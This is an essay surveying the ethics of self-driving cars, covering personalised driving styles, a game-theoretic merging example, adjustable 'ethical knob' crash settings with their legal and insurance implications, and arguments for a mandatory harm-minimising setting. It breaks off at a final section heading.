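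Two larger surveys found the same tendency and linked it to trust. Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, asked 103 people how fast they would drive in various conditions and how fast they would want an automated car to go. They wanted the car to go about 3 km/h slower than they would. In the researchers' statistical model, the gap was nearly 8 km/h for people who trusted automated cars least and disappeared for those who trusted them most. Craig and Nojoumian, in *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, scored 352 people's answers from 0 (cautious) to 1 (aggressive). The average was 0.48 for their own driving and 0.38 for the car they wanted, but people who trusted the technology showed no significant difference between the two.

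Other experiments have had mixed results. In *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, participants chose nearly the same speed whether they drove manually (99 km/h) or with partial automation (96 km/h). In *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation*, drivers preferred a system that changed lanes quite differently from how they did, apparently because they did not have to intervene.

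Differences in trust could explain much of this disagreement. If so, the preference for a defensive car may fade as people get used to automation, and other road users shouldn't rely on it. For now, a system that copies people's driving will probably give many of them a more aggressive car than they want and put other people at more risk without benefiting the passenger.

One way around the problem is to learn from how people correct the car. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tried this at Porsche with a system that controls only speed. When a driver presses a pedal, the system records the speeds they choose and where on the road they choose them. It shifts the change slightly earlier, since people react late, and averages it with the existing speed plan, since people overcorrect. On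 the next drive, it follows the new plan.

The researchers tested the system on 43 regular users of driver assistance, in a simulator with a moving platform. Drivers overrode the ordinary version for 55 per cent of the driving time and the learning version for 23 per cent. Forty of the 43 preferred the learning version's speeds, and average overall satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.3 out of 5. Everyone tried the ordinary version first, so practice may account for part of the improvement. Several participants who rated the learning version lower overall still preferred its speeds, but disliked not knowing why the car sped up or slowed down.

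This method doesn't assume that people want either their own style or a more defensive one. But only the driver gives feedback, so a pedestrian beside the road has no way to correct the car. The ordinary version never exceeds the speed limit by itself, while the learning version can if the driver has repeatedly pressed the accelerator.

### A merging game

Personal styles also have to fit together. In this invented example, two cars reach a merge at the same time, and each either tries to go first (assertive) or yields. If one goes and the other yields, the car that goes loses no time and the other loses 2 seconds. If both yield, they hesitate and lose 3 seconds each. If both go, they brake hard and might crash, which is as bad for each as losing 20 seconds.

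| | B is assertive | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A is assertive | A loses 20, B loses 20 | A loses 0, B loses 2 |
| A yields | A loses 2, B loses 0 | A loses 3, B loses 3 |

The best choice depends on the other car. Yielding is better against an assertive car (2 instead of 20), and going is better against a yielding car (0 instead of 3). Both cars do well if exactly one yields, but nothing in the situation determines which one.

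Without a convention, each car has to guess what the other will do. Suppose each is assertive with probability p. An assertive car then loses 20p seconds on average, and a yielding car loses 2p + 3(1 − p), or 3 − p. In equilibrium the two losses are equal, since otherwise each car would always choose the option with the smaller loss. This gives p = 1/7 and an average loss of 20/7, or about 2.9 seconds per car. Both cars yield in 73 per cent of meetings and both go in 2 per cent.

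A rule that fixes who yields, such as "the car on the ramp gives way", reduces the total delay to 2 seconds, or an average of 1 second per driver. Drivers share this delay evenly only if they are on the ramp as often as on the main road.

A driver who expects the other car to follow the rule does worse by breaking it. The driver on the ramp would lose 20 instead of 2, and the driver on the main road would lose 3 instead of 0. Even completely selfish drivers therefore have a reason to comply without fines, as long as they know the rule and expect others to follow it. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, which is how some proponents of a mandatory ethics setting see crash settings.

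Driving profiles can't replace a shared cue for who goes first. Suppose a share a of cars is always assertive, the rest always yield, and nobody can tell which is which. The average delay per car is then 21a² − 4a + 3 seconds. The minimum is 2.8 seconds, when just under 10 per cent of cars are assertive, and the delay rises to 6.25 seconds if half are. A fixed profile works badly because each car needs to go first in some meetings and yield in others, depending on a cue that both drivers interpret the same way.

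A very defensive car can also weaken the convention. If other drivers learn that it always yields, they save time by going first even when the convention requires them to wait. Its passengers then lose 2 seconds at every merge, and when two such cars meet, each loses 3 seconds.

### Unfamiliar styles on the road

Human drivers already seem to use an informal convention for who goes first when merging. In merging data analysed in *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (2026), a car was more likely to go first the larger its projected lead at the merge point. For a given lead, however, the faster car was less likely to go first. Two language models acting as drivers reproduced the effect of the lead but not of speed, so software can learn the obvious part of a convention without learning the rest.

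*Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) studied how people react to a car that merges in an unfamiliar way. Twenty drivers, in pairs, wore virtual reality headsets and completed 40 merges each, sometimes from the ramp and sometimes on the main road. The researchers told them that their partner would always be driving the other car, but in half the merges it was controlled by software designed to predict human reactions. The experiment therefore compared human driving with only one automated style.

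Drivers spent longer looking at the automated car and felt safe less often after merging with it. Collisions occurred in about 3 per cent of merges with the software and 1 per cent with a human, but the difference was not statistically significant. Thirteen of the 20 participants noticed that cars of certain colours behaved differently. Several described the automated ones as unpredictable or aggressive, and one complained of "abrupt speed changes". The researchers had to retune the software for their simulator, so some of the roughness may come from their version of it.

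Of the 13 drivers, five took the initiative, for example by speeding up to get in front, while seven became more cautious and kept their distance or waited for the other car to act. These are the two choices that players in the merging game need to coordinate. Because the same odd behaviour made some drivers assertive and others yielding, the automated car is less able to predict them in turn.

Some participants used the colours to decide how to treat each car. On real roads, people might similarly learn what to expect from a make of automated car if every car of that make drove alike. Personalisation makes this harder because two identical-looking cars could behave quite differently. People's own driving styles also affect how they feel around automated cars. In *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, aggressive and moderate drivers felt more comfortable following a human-driven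 car than an automated one, and defensive drivers felt safer around automated cars than the other two groups did.

An automated car can try to work out other drivers' styles by testing them. In a simulation from *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a car on a ramp speeds up as if to merge and watches how other drivers respond. In one run, an aggressive driver accelerated half a second later to close the gap, so the car merged in front of a more conservative driver further back. When all the drivers on the main road were aggressive, the car kept slowing down until it could merge. This approach avoids conflict, but cautious drivers end up letting in most of the merging traffic.

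Driving styles also affect how much traffic a road can carry. *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (2026) reports simulations in which cars that kept a longer time gap to the car ahead reduced the road's capacity. By a rough calculation, a lane of five-metre cars travelling at 100 km/h carries about 3,050 cars an hour with one-second gaps, 1,650 with two-second gaps, and 2,140 with an even mix. On a busy road, a passenger who chooses the longer gap makes the trip safer for themselves and the car in front, but the people behind bear most of the delay.

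## The ethical knob: letting the passenger weigh lives

Driving profiles and learned styles change the risk to other people as a side effect, whereas a personal ethics setting would alter it deliberately. Philosophers were already debating this idea in 2014, well before Tesla offered a choice of driving profiles.

### Millar and Lin

Jason Millar, who taught robot ethics at Carleton University in Ottawa, described what he called the tunnel problem in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). A self-driving car is about to enter a narrow tunnel on a single-lane mountain road when a child runs out, trips and blocks the entrance. The car can hit and kill the child, or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. An override button wouldn't solve this because there may be no time to react, as Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem* points out, so somebody has to decide beforehand what the car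 will do.

Most of the debate concerned what the car should do, but Millar argued that the passenger should decide. He considered the tunnel problem an end-of-life decision for the passenger, and medicine already leaves such decisions to the patient. Cancer patients decide whether to have chemotherapy, and dying patients decide whether doctors should attempt resuscitation. Doctors who impose their own answer are being paternalistic. An engineer who fixes one answer for every passenger is similarly paternalistic, and the choice is arbitrary because no answer is right for everyone. A very old passenger might always choose to die rather than kill a child, and a devoted animal lover might choose to hit the wall even to spare a deer. Millar thought designers could limit which decisions require the passenger's input, much as doctors seek explicit consent only for decisions serious enough to need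 it.

Two months later, Patrick Lin (2014) attacked adjustable settings in *Here's a terrible idea*, published in Wired. He imagined one customer whose car values the owner's life above all others, a second whose car values all lives equally, and a third whose car keeps the owner's legal costs down. Manufacturers might welcome these settings because they would no longer be blamed for hard decisions. But Lin argued that the settings only shift responsibility to the customer, who may then be solely answerable for a death. He added that an injury resulting from a chosen setting may count as premeditated if the user foresaw it.

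The Conversation's *Self-driving cars need adjustable ethics set by owners* reports that Lin wants carmakers to write a code of conduct for their cars, and governments to regulate if the code proves inadequate. It also cites a survey in which 44 per cent of respondents wanted to choose how the car behaves in an emergency, about 33 per cent preferred that lawmakers decide, and only 12 per cent preferred that the carmaker decide.

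### Three modes and three crashes

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, turned the idea into a specific design and examined its legal consequences. They worried that many people would refuse to use cars with a compulsory impartial setting. They also expected that carmakers, if allowed to choose the setting, would favour their customers over pedestrians.

Their knob has three modes. Altruistic mode gives other people's lives more weight than the passengers', egoistic mode does the opposite, and impartial mode weighs all lives equally and minimises the number of deaths. The researchers applied these modes to three cases of unavoidable harm in which the car can either stay on course or swerve.

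| Who dies if the car stays on course, or if it swerves | Altruistic | Impartial | Egoistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several pedestrians, or one passer-by | Swerves | Swerves | Swerves |
| One pedestrian, or the passenger | Swerves | Tie | Stays on course |
| Several pedestrians, or the passenger | Swerves | Swerves | Stays on course |

The knob makes no difference in the first case, because the passenger is in no danger. In the second, the impartial car needs a tie-breaker, which could be a fixed default or a random choice. A car in egoistic mode would kill any number of pedestrians to save one passenger, while one in altruistic mode would sacrifice a full load of passengers to save one pedestrian. Passengers could change the setting to suit the trip, for instance when they have a child on board. Egoistic mode could also prioritize the passenger's family.

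### Weights between 0 and 1

A real car can seldom predict with certainty who will die, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous knob that gives the passenger's life a weight of x and a third party's life a weight of 1 − x. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of that person's death and takes the action with the smaller expected loss.

At x = 0.6, the passenger's life counts 1.5 times as much as a stranger's. In their example, swerving has a 0.5 chance of killing the passenger and going straight has a 0.9 chance of killing the third party:

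expected loss from swerving = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

expected loss from going straight = 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

The car swerves. If the third party's risk were 0.7 instead of 0.9, the second loss would fall to 0.28 and the car would go straight. An impartial car would still swerve, because a 0.5 chance of a death is better than a 0.7 chance.

More generally, if p is the passenger's risk from swerving and q is the third party's risk from going straight, the car swerves when p/q is less than (1 − x)/x. At x = 0.6 that limit is two thirds, so with p at 0.5 the car swerves only when q is above 0.75. If it estimates q as 0.7 when q is really 0.8, it will go straight even though its passenger's setting requires it to swerve. An impartial car also has a threshold, but in this example it is at q = 0.5, where a mistake adds fewer expected deaths.

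When several people are in danger, the car multiplies each loss by the number of people who face it. With four passengers, two third parties and the risks from the first example, swerving scores 1.2 and going straight scores 0.72, so the car goes straight because that loss is lower. It would do the same if the passenger weighed all lives equally, because swerving would cause 2.0 deaths on average and going straight 1.8.

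Extreme settings give much more disturbing results. At x = 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain rather than swerve and expose its passenger to a 10 per cent risk of death (a weighted harm of 0.05 against 0.095). At x = 0.99, it would do so to avoid a 2 per cent risk.

The knob's designer still has to choose a rule for comparing risks among people outside the car, and the paper compares two. In its example, going straight has a 0.9 chance of killing one pedestrian, while swerving has a 0.6 chance of killing each of three passers-by. A car that minimises expected deaths goes straight, because the expected number of deaths is then 0.9 instead of 1.8. A rule proposed by the philosopher Derek Leben, based on John Rawls's theory of justice, protects whoever would be worst off. A car following this rule swerves, because the greatest risk to any one person is then 0.6 instead of 0.9.

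Contissa and colleagues find Leben's answer counterintuitive because, for someone who didn't know which of the four people they would be, the average risk would be 22.5 per cent if the car went straight and 45 per cent if it swerved. Contissa and colleagues have more sympathy for his rule when the injuries are certain but differ in severity, as when either one person would lose the use of both legs or three people would each lose the use of one. The knob can't settle this disagreement because the passenger's life isn't at stake in either example.

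### The necessity defence

The legal case for the knob starts from the defence of necessity, which can excuse someone who harms another person to escape a danger. The details vary between countries, but Contissa and colleagues identify two common requirements. The person must face a present danger of serious bodily harm that they did not cause and could not otherwise avoid, and their response must be proportionate to it.

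They argue that a human driver who did not create the danger could justify staying on course in all three crash cases. In the first, the driver can appeal to the difference between deliberately killing one person and letting several die. In the other two, the driver can plead necessity, even if saving their own life means several other people die.

A programmer is in a much weaker position. Programming the car to stay on course is as deliberate as programming it to swerve, so the programmer can't claim merely to have let events happen. The programmer isn't in danger either, and legal systems differ on whether necessity covers a person who kills one stranger to save another. The philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio argues that it generally does not. Contissa and colleagues conclude that no jurisdiction would accept a program that kills several pedestrians to save one passenger, although the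 law might excuse a driver who did the same.

The knob returns the decision to someone whose own life is at stake. A passenger who chose egoistic mode could plead necessity in the second and third cases, as a driver could. The defence would remove only criminal liability, so the passenger might still owe compensation. The manufacturer would have roughly the same liability as the maker of an ordinary car, unless the knob allowed settings that led to illegal behaviour.

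The necessity defence requires a present danger, and there is none when a passenger sets the knob in their driveway. Contissa and colleagues accept that a passenger who chooses beforehand, like a programmer, loses the distinction between killing and letting die. But they argue that necessity may still apply because the passenger's life is at risk in the crash and the passenger anticipated this when choosing. A court could just as well treat that anticipation as evidence against the passenger, who had months to think about the choice and faced no emergency when making it.

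That is close to Lin's point about premeditation. Taken literally, his objection is too broad, because a government that sets a speed limit also foresees deaths, and so does a manufacturer that installs an impartial policy. Foresight alone can't distinguish a personal setting from its alternatives. The objection is much more convincing against extreme settings, where a person has calmly decided that a stranger should die to spare them a 2 per cent risk.

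A knob would also give the law a clearer reason to hold users responsible. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, 2014) considers whether users could fairly be liable for failing to watch the road and intervene. A passenger who sets a knob has at least made a decision that affects the outcome. They may not have understood that decision, though, since few people could say what x = 0.6 would do in a given crash.

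Contissa and colleagues doubt that necessity could cover a passenger who values their own life 99 times as much as anyone else's. They leave regulators or courts to decide how much selfishness is acceptable. Any such limit would also rule out their original egoistic mode, which is equivalent to setting x at 1 and giving strangers' lives no weight.

### Charging for selfish settings

The paper's other way of restraining selfish passengers is insurance. A higher x raises the risk to third parties, so insurers should charge a higher premium or offer less cover. In principle this corrects the externality, because the passenger pays for the expected harm to others.

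A rough calculation with made-up figures suggests that the charge would be tiny. Suppose that each year one car in 100,000 is in a crash where its setting affects whether the passenger or a third party is killed. Suppose also that an egoistic setting makes the third party's death 50 percentage points more likely than an impartial one does, and that compensation for a death is $1 million. The insurer's expected extra cost is then 0.00001 × 0.5 × $1,000,000, or $5 per car a year, which almost anyone who wanted the egoistic setting would pay.

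A regulator could set a much higher charge to discourage people from buying priority, but then wealthy passengers could still buy it while poorer ones couldn't. Either way, the money would go to the victim's family after a death the victim never agreed to risk. Insurers would also need a record of the knob's position at the time of each crash, since passengers could change it between trips.

### People who did not choose the setting

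Millar's comparison with medicine is weaker when the passenger's choice endangers someone who has not consented. A patient who refuses chemotherapy risks their own life, and so does a passenger who chooses the tunnel wall. Respect for autonomy is a good reason to allow both choices. But a passenger who chooses to hit the child is making an end-of-life decision for someone else. Hospitals don't let one patient decide that another should go without treatment, however personal the decision feels. The analogy therefore supports settings from impartial to altruistic, but more selfish settings need a further argument.

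Most people don't think they must value a stranger's life exactly as much as their own, and few would condemn a driver who failed to steer into a wall. This may justify a modest preference for the passenger's own life, such as x = 0.6. It doesn't justify an unlimited preference, and it is less persuasive when the person at risk is a child on foot who gets nothing from the car.

A knob with more detailed settings could have worse results. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* warns that if cars could respond to demographic features, people would program them to save their own families or people like themselves. The paper calls this another route to the tyranny of the majority, and adds that choices in each person's interest could leave everyone worse off. German law already bars cars from weighing lives by personal characteristics. The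 knob Contissa and colleagues propose is narrower because it distinguishes only passengers, and perhaps their families, from everyone else.

Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair hold that the public has to decide whom self-driving cars should save, according to Hölzer's (2025) review of their book in *Enter Technico*. A public decision would give pedestrians and other people outside the car a say, but it would remove the individual choice that Millar wanted to protect.

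Fellow passengers may not have consented either. In the example with four passengers, Contissa and colleagues use a single setting for the whole car, which leaves open what happens when riders disagree. Suppose Ann, whose setting is 0.2, shares a car with Ben, whose setting is 0.8. Swerving has a 0.3 chance of killing each of them, and going straight has a 0.9 chance of killing a pedestrian. On Ann's setting the car swerves, because the weighted expected deaths are 0.12 for swerving and 0.72 for going straight. On Ben's setting they are 0.48 and 0.18, so the car goes straight. If the car averages the two settings, it weighs all three lives equally and swerves, so Ben bears a risk he tried to avoid.

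The car could instead apply each rider's setting only to that rider's own life. Ann's life would then count a quarter as much as the pedestrian's, and Ben's four times as much. Swerving scores 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 4, or 1.275, against 0.9 for going straight, so the car hits the pedestrian. With this method, Ann's setting can't reduce the weight given to Ben's life, but one selfish rider can determine the outcome even if everyone else in the car is altruistic.

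With three or more riders, the car could use the median of their chosen settings. This discourages them from lying about their preferences, as it does when they vote on a shared speed. But the median could expose a rider to a risk they had refused, and the pedestrian still has no vote.

Sometimes the person who sets the knob isn't in the car. An owner who lends out a car faces no danger in the crash, and so would find it as hard to plead necessity as a programmer would. A parent who sends a child on a trip alone might find it easier, because the defence is less controversial for someone protecting close family.

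### A dial for everyday driving

A passenger's claim to choose seems stronger when the choice is about ordinary driving. In *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy*, Himmelreich (2020) gives the example of left turns across oncoming traffic in countries that drive on the right, which are among the most dangerous common manoeuvres. A car can drive around the block instead, which is safer but slower, or save time by darting through small gaps. Merging onto a motorway and taking a short cut through a school zone involve similar trade-offs.

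If 100,000 cars each make ten such turns a day, with a 1 in 10 million chance of injury per turn, there will be about 37 injuries a year. Replacing every turn with a perfectly safe detour that takes an extra minute would add about 6.1 million hours of travel a year, or 19 years per injury prevented. Thoughtful people could disagree about whether preventing an injury is worth that much time.

Himmelreich argues that neither moral theory nor opinion research can settle such a disagreement. We don't know which moral theory is correct, and even a correct one would not automatically justify forcing people to follow it. Surveys and driving data can reveal prejudice, such as drivers yielding less readily to pedestrians of some races, and can measure disagreement without showing how to resolve it. He turns instead to political philosophy, which deals with disagreement among reasonable people, the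 value of their freedom to decide for themselves, and the question of who has the authority to make rules for everyone. He suggests that letting passengers set at least some of the driving parameters would address all three concerns.

He applies this reasoning both to everyday driving and to choices about who dies, which he also considers political. But his proposal is easier to defend for left turns. The passenger bears the delay and much of the risk, so the choice is largely about their own life. They can see what the setting does on every trip and change it if they dislike the result, whereas someone who sets an ethical knob may not see its effect until it kills somebody. Insurers would also have many ordinary claims to help them work out a fair price.

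However, the difference is one of degree. Fossa (2022), in *Autonomy and Automation*, lists the distance a car leaves to vulnerable road users among the features that might restrict a passenger's autonomy. In the earlier example of a car passing a cyclist, moving over cut the cyclist's risk of death by 1 in a million and raised the passenger's by 0.5 in a million. If the passenger's life has a weight of x and the cyclist's 1 − x, the car moves over as long as x is below two thirds. A passing-distance setting is therefore an ethical knob applied to very small risks, and it may affect more lives in total than one reserved for unavoidable crashes.

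Fossa also observes that control over driving decisions is only one kind of autonomy. Full automation takes those decisions away, but it gives people who can't drive because of a disability the freedom to travel. He is unsure whether setting preferences in advance would give passengers enough control to count as deciding for themselves.

*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) includes a training case for engineers that shows where a passenger's control might end. A robotaxi passenger who is late for a train selects "fastest route" and asks the car not to "drive like a tourist". The car slows down near a school and later moves carefully past cyclists and double-parked cars, while the passenger repeatedly tells it to go faster. They miss the train by three minutes and complain that "fastest" was misleading. That complaint is fair, since the option evidently affected the route but not how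 cautiously the car drove. But it was unfair to demand that the car speed past a school, because the passenger would save time while the children would bear most of the danger.

*Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* argues for a hybrid of personal and mandatory settings, in which the law requires certain defaults. For everyday driving, such a scheme could let passengers freely choose gentler braking or more room for cyclists, but limit how far they could go the other way. With a limit of x = 0.6, the car in the cyclist example would still move over, since 0.6 is below two thirds.

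## The mandatory ethics setting: one rule for every car

A limit on selfish settings would still leave passengers some choice. In 2017 Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued that the law should remove that choice and require every car to minimise harm to everyone affected. They reasoned that letting passengers choose their own settings would create a prisoner's dilemma, so even a completely selfish person has a reason to want one rule for everybody.

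### Why free choice might fail

When people disagree about ethics, the usual liberal response is to let individuals decide for themselves. Pan explains in *Autonomous cars* (2022), a summary of Gogoll and Müller's paper, that a personal ethics setting fits this response because neither the government nor a carmaker has the moral authority to decide for everyone. But one person's crash setting changes other people's chances of survival, so each person has to consider what others will choose.

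Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, describe how Gogoll and Müller expect letting people choose their own ethics settings to go wrong. People can choose a selfish setting, which protects the car's occupants above all else, or one that minimises harm overall. Some choose the selfish setting from the start. Others would sacrifice themselves to save a greater number, but only if other people would do the same, so they switch to the selfish setting when they realise that selfish passengers are taking advantage of them. Only those who would minimise harm whatever anyone else did don't switch. In the end nearly every car protects its own occupants, and everyone is in more danger than if all the cars had minimised harm.

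Gogoll and Müller doubt that carmakers could solve the problem with a voluntary standard. The large manufacturers are spread around the world, and agreeing on a standard is especially hard when customers want something else. Gogoll and Müller therefore want a legal standard that binds manufacturers directly.

### Three people in two cars

Their model has three people in two cars, one travelling alone and two together. Harm is unavoidable, and everyone in one of the cars must die. One car's ethics setting determines which car that is, and each car is equally likely to be the one whose setting applies. Each person is equally likely to be the one travelling alone.

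If every setting is selfish, the deciding car saves its own occupants. Half the time that car carries two people, and one person dies. The other half it carries one person, and two people die, so the expected number of deaths is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. If every car minimises harm, the person travelling alone always dies, so the expected number is 1.

In Gogoll and Müller's model, the risk of death for one person, Johanna, depends on her setting and on everyone else's. The figures below come from counting the cases in the model, not from the paper's formulas.

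| Johanna's setting | Everyone else's setting | Her risk if alone | Her risk if sharing | Her overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Harm-minimising | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Harm-minimising | Harm-minimising | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Selfish | Selfish | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Harm-minimising | Selfish | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Her overall risk is one third of her risk when alone plus two thirds of her risk when sharing. In the last row, for example, she dies whenever she is alone, because neither car would save her. When she shares, she dies if the other car decides, which is half the time. Her overall risk is therefore 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2, or 2/3. Her setting matters only when she is alone, because a car with two people in it saves them under either setting.

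Johanna reduces her risk by 1/6 if she chooses the selfish setting, whatever the others do (from 1/3 to 1/6, or from 2/3 to 1/2). The other two have the same incentive. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because if all three act on that incentive, each has a risk of 1/2 instead of the 1/3 they would have if they all minimised harm. These figures agree with the paper's totals, since three risks of 1/3 add up to 1 expected death and three risks of 1/2 add up to 1.5.

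In the model, Johanna's selfish setting saves her in one crash in six and kills both of the others in that crash. It raises her chance of surviving a crash by 1/6, and the externality is a 1/6 reduction in each of the others' chances. A person who cared about strangers at least half as much as about themselves would not make that trade. Contissa and colleagues proposed an ethical knob that gives the passenger's life a weight of x and a stranger's life a weight of 1 − x. If x is below two thirds, a car with one occupant would sacrifice them to save two strangers. The dilemma therefore arises only among people who value their own life more than the lives of two strangers. A milder preference, such as x = 0.6, causes no extra deaths in this model.

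The dilemma also depends on the groups being unequal in size. If each car carries one person, one person dies under either setting, so a rule that minimises deaths saves no extra lives. Since people often travel alone, the benefit of a mandatory rule is probably smaller than in the model.

### Evidence from simulations and experiments

Some traffic rules spread without a law. *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (2017) simulates cars that gradually adopt whichever give-way rules work best for them. If more cars give way to the right than to the left, the whole population moves towards giving way to the right. If no rule about sides is available, the population can settle with half the cars never giving way and half always doing so. If a rule about sides then appears, it can take over because cars that follow it do better.

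Harm-minimising settings can't spread like this. Suppose a large population has many crashes like the one in the model, and a share f of people choose the selfish setting. Someone who minimises harm has a risk of (1 + f)/3. A selfish person's risk is always 1/6 lower, so anyone who minimises harm would be safer if they switched, however many others minimise harm. If half the population is selfish, for instance, the risks are 1/2 and 1/3.

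Ordinary driving may create a similar dilemma with much smaller risks. Tolksdorf and colleagues point out that driving that is safe for the car itself may disregard other road users' safety if the software leaves out their perspective. If every car took slightly more risk to protect others, most people might gain more safety from the way other cars drove than they lost from the way their own did.

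Passengers may also have little to gain by evading a mandatory ethics setting. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* uses 2,000 simulated scenarios to compare a selfish planner with one designed to distribute risk fairly. Some scenarios were recordings of real traffic, and others were built to be dangerous. The fair planner moved risk from vulnerable road users to the car, but the car's risk stayed similar to its level under the selfish planner, and it rose by less than the risk to vulnerable road users fell. Passengers would therefore lose little under a mandatory rule of this kind.

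People also don't always choose selfishly when they could. Verdict reports an experiment in which 1,225 volunteers played computerised games where a selfish choice benefits the player unless everyone makes it. They cooperated more when programming a self-driving car than when driving themselves. The researchers had expected the reverse, and concluded that short-term rewards are less obvious to someone writing a program. No volunteer's life was at stake, so the experiment is weak evidence about crash settings, but it counts against the prediction that selfish choices will displace all others.

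The fact that people would choose their setting in advance also weakens another argument for a mandatory rule. *Ethical decision-making in autonomous vehicles* (Sell, 2023) argues that governments and industry should set the rule because people are prone to abandon their moral principles when tempted. But temptation is probably strongest in the middle of a crash, and someone who chooses a setting at home has time to act on their principles.

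### People who usually travel alone

Gogoll and Müller also argue that the mandatory rule should be the one that harms the fewest people. Nobody knows what position they will occupy in a future crash, so each person should treat every position as equally likely. A self-interested person will then want this rule, because it gives them the best chance of escaping harm.

Hübner and White point out that the economist John Harsanyi argued in much the same way about how a just society should distribute resources. Suppose a society has N positions, and position i has a utility of U_i, meaning how well off the person in it would be. Someone with an equal chance of each position has this expected utility:

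expected utility = (U_1 + U_2 + ... + U_N) / N

This is also the society's average utility, so a selfish person who might end up anywhere would choose the society with the highest average.

Harsanyi assumed equal chances as a requirement of fairness, to make people choose as if they might be anyone. Gogoll and Müller instead treat equal chances as a fact about what people can know. This assumption is often false, because someone who drives to work alone every day can predict fairly well which car they will be in.

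Suppose Johanna is always the person travelling alone. If everyone has a selfish setting, her risk of dying in one of these crashes is 1/2. The mandatory rule raises her risk to 1 and lowers that of the other two from 1/2 to 0. More generally, if she is alone in a share s of such crashes, her risk is s under the mandatory rule and 1/2 under selfish settings, so she benefits from the rule only if s is less than 1/2.

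People like Johanna could even be a majority. Suppose everyone is in these crashes equally often, six in ten people are alone in 55 per cent of theirs, and the rest are almost never alone. The mandatory rule would save one life for every two crashes, but it would raise that majority's risk from 50 to 55 per cent. They would vote against it if they cared only about their own safety.

Gogoll and Müller notice that their rule gives people a reason to share cars. They say the effect would depend on factors such as how much people value time alone, and that more sharing might reduce traffic and accidents. They also consider whether people would pay others to ride with them for protection, and think this very unlikely. But if sharing a car makes someone safer, positions in a crash aren't a matter of pure chance. A person who lives alone or works at night can't easily find someone to ride with.

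In this model, randomizing the rule would not solve the problem. Suppose the law required cars to sacrifice the person travelling alone with probability p and the pair otherwise. The expected number of deaths would be p + 2(1 − p), or 2 − p. This is lower than the 1.5 deaths expected under selfish settings only if p is above one half. But any p above one half leaves the person who always travels alone worse off than under selfish settings.

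Some rules would harm them less. If the car saved each group with a probability proportional to its size, the person alone would die two thirds of the time and the expected number of deaths would be 1.33. The "ethical" version of the driving software in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* makes a comparable compromise for everyday risks. It is designed to reduce the average risk, with an added penalty when some people's risk is much greater than others'. A society might reasonably prefer such a rule because it is fairer, but couldn't claim that everyone gains from it.

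### Pedestrians and bystanders

Pedestrians are at risk from other people's settings but have no setting of their own to make less selfish in return. Suppose a car must kill either its one passenger or two pedestrians. With a selfish setting it kills the pedestrians, and with a harm-minimising setting it kills the passenger. For someone who is the passenger in nine out of ten such crashes and a pedestrian in the tenth, a mandatory harm-minimising setting raises their risk of dying in one from 10 to 90 per cent. This isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because the rule benefits people who mostly walk at the expense of people who mostly drive.

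In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović quotes an example that Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan published in 2019. Two companies sell cars that prevent 80 of every 100 deaths that would otherwise happen. The remaining 20 deaths are 10 passengers and 10 pedestrians with the first company's cars, and 2 passengers and 18 pedestrians with the second's. Buyers would flock to the second company. The total number of deaths would stay the same, so the objection to this outcome has to be that it is unfair to pedestrians.

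Gogoll and Müller leave open whether "all people affected" includes pedestrians. Hübner and White reply that Gogoll and Müller's argument cannot consistently exclude anyone, since it assumes that a person is as likely to be a bystander as anything else. Hübner and White think this is a flaw, because a car should not treat someone sitting in a café as it treats people on the road.

They compare the argument to the survival lottery, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Harris. In the lottery, whenever organ transplants could save two or more dying patients, a computer picks a healthy person at random, and doctors kill that person for their organs. Everyone's chance of survival goes up, so a self-interested person who is equally likely to end up in any position should welcome the lottery. Most people find it unacceptable. If Gogoll and Müller's reasoning also supports the lottery, it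 must be leaving out something important.

Hübner and White propose adding the constraint that cars should minimise harm among the people already involved in a crash without endangering anyone uninvolved, for instance by driving onto a pavement. They offer two definitions of "uninvolved". One follows Philippa Foot's distinction between harming people and failing to help them, and covers anyone who would be safe if the car took no action. The other follows Judith Jarvis Thomson's work on the claims people have against each other, and covers anyone who can reasonably expect to be safe where they are and has not accepted the risks of traffic.

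The definitions differ on whether a car may swerve into a motorist in the next lane to save five people. Under Foot's distinction it may not, because the motorist is uninvolved. Under Thomson's approach it may, because the motorist has accepted the risks of driving. Hübner and White don't choose between the definitions, but lawmakers would have to.

The definition based on Foot has another problem. Foot thought that the driver of a runaway tram harms people whichever way it goes, and so should steer towards the smaller group. If a car's software is like that driver, the distinction between harming and failing to help disappears. Hübner and White answer that the software's designer is more like a bystander next to the track. This is doubtful, because the designer also decides what the car does when it stays on course. Thomson's approach avoids the problem, because a person in a café has a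 strong claim to safety whoever is steering.

Under either constraint, more people would sometimes die, as when a car hits five people on the road instead of one on the pavement. In return, people on the pavement would know that no calculation could make them a target. Hübner and White add that other drivers can more easily predict a car with fixed limits. ERCIM News describes a proposal that also relies on predictability. Designers would write a few simple rules of behaviour, ask all road users to agree to them, and publicise them so that people knew what to expect.

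### The case for no ethics settings

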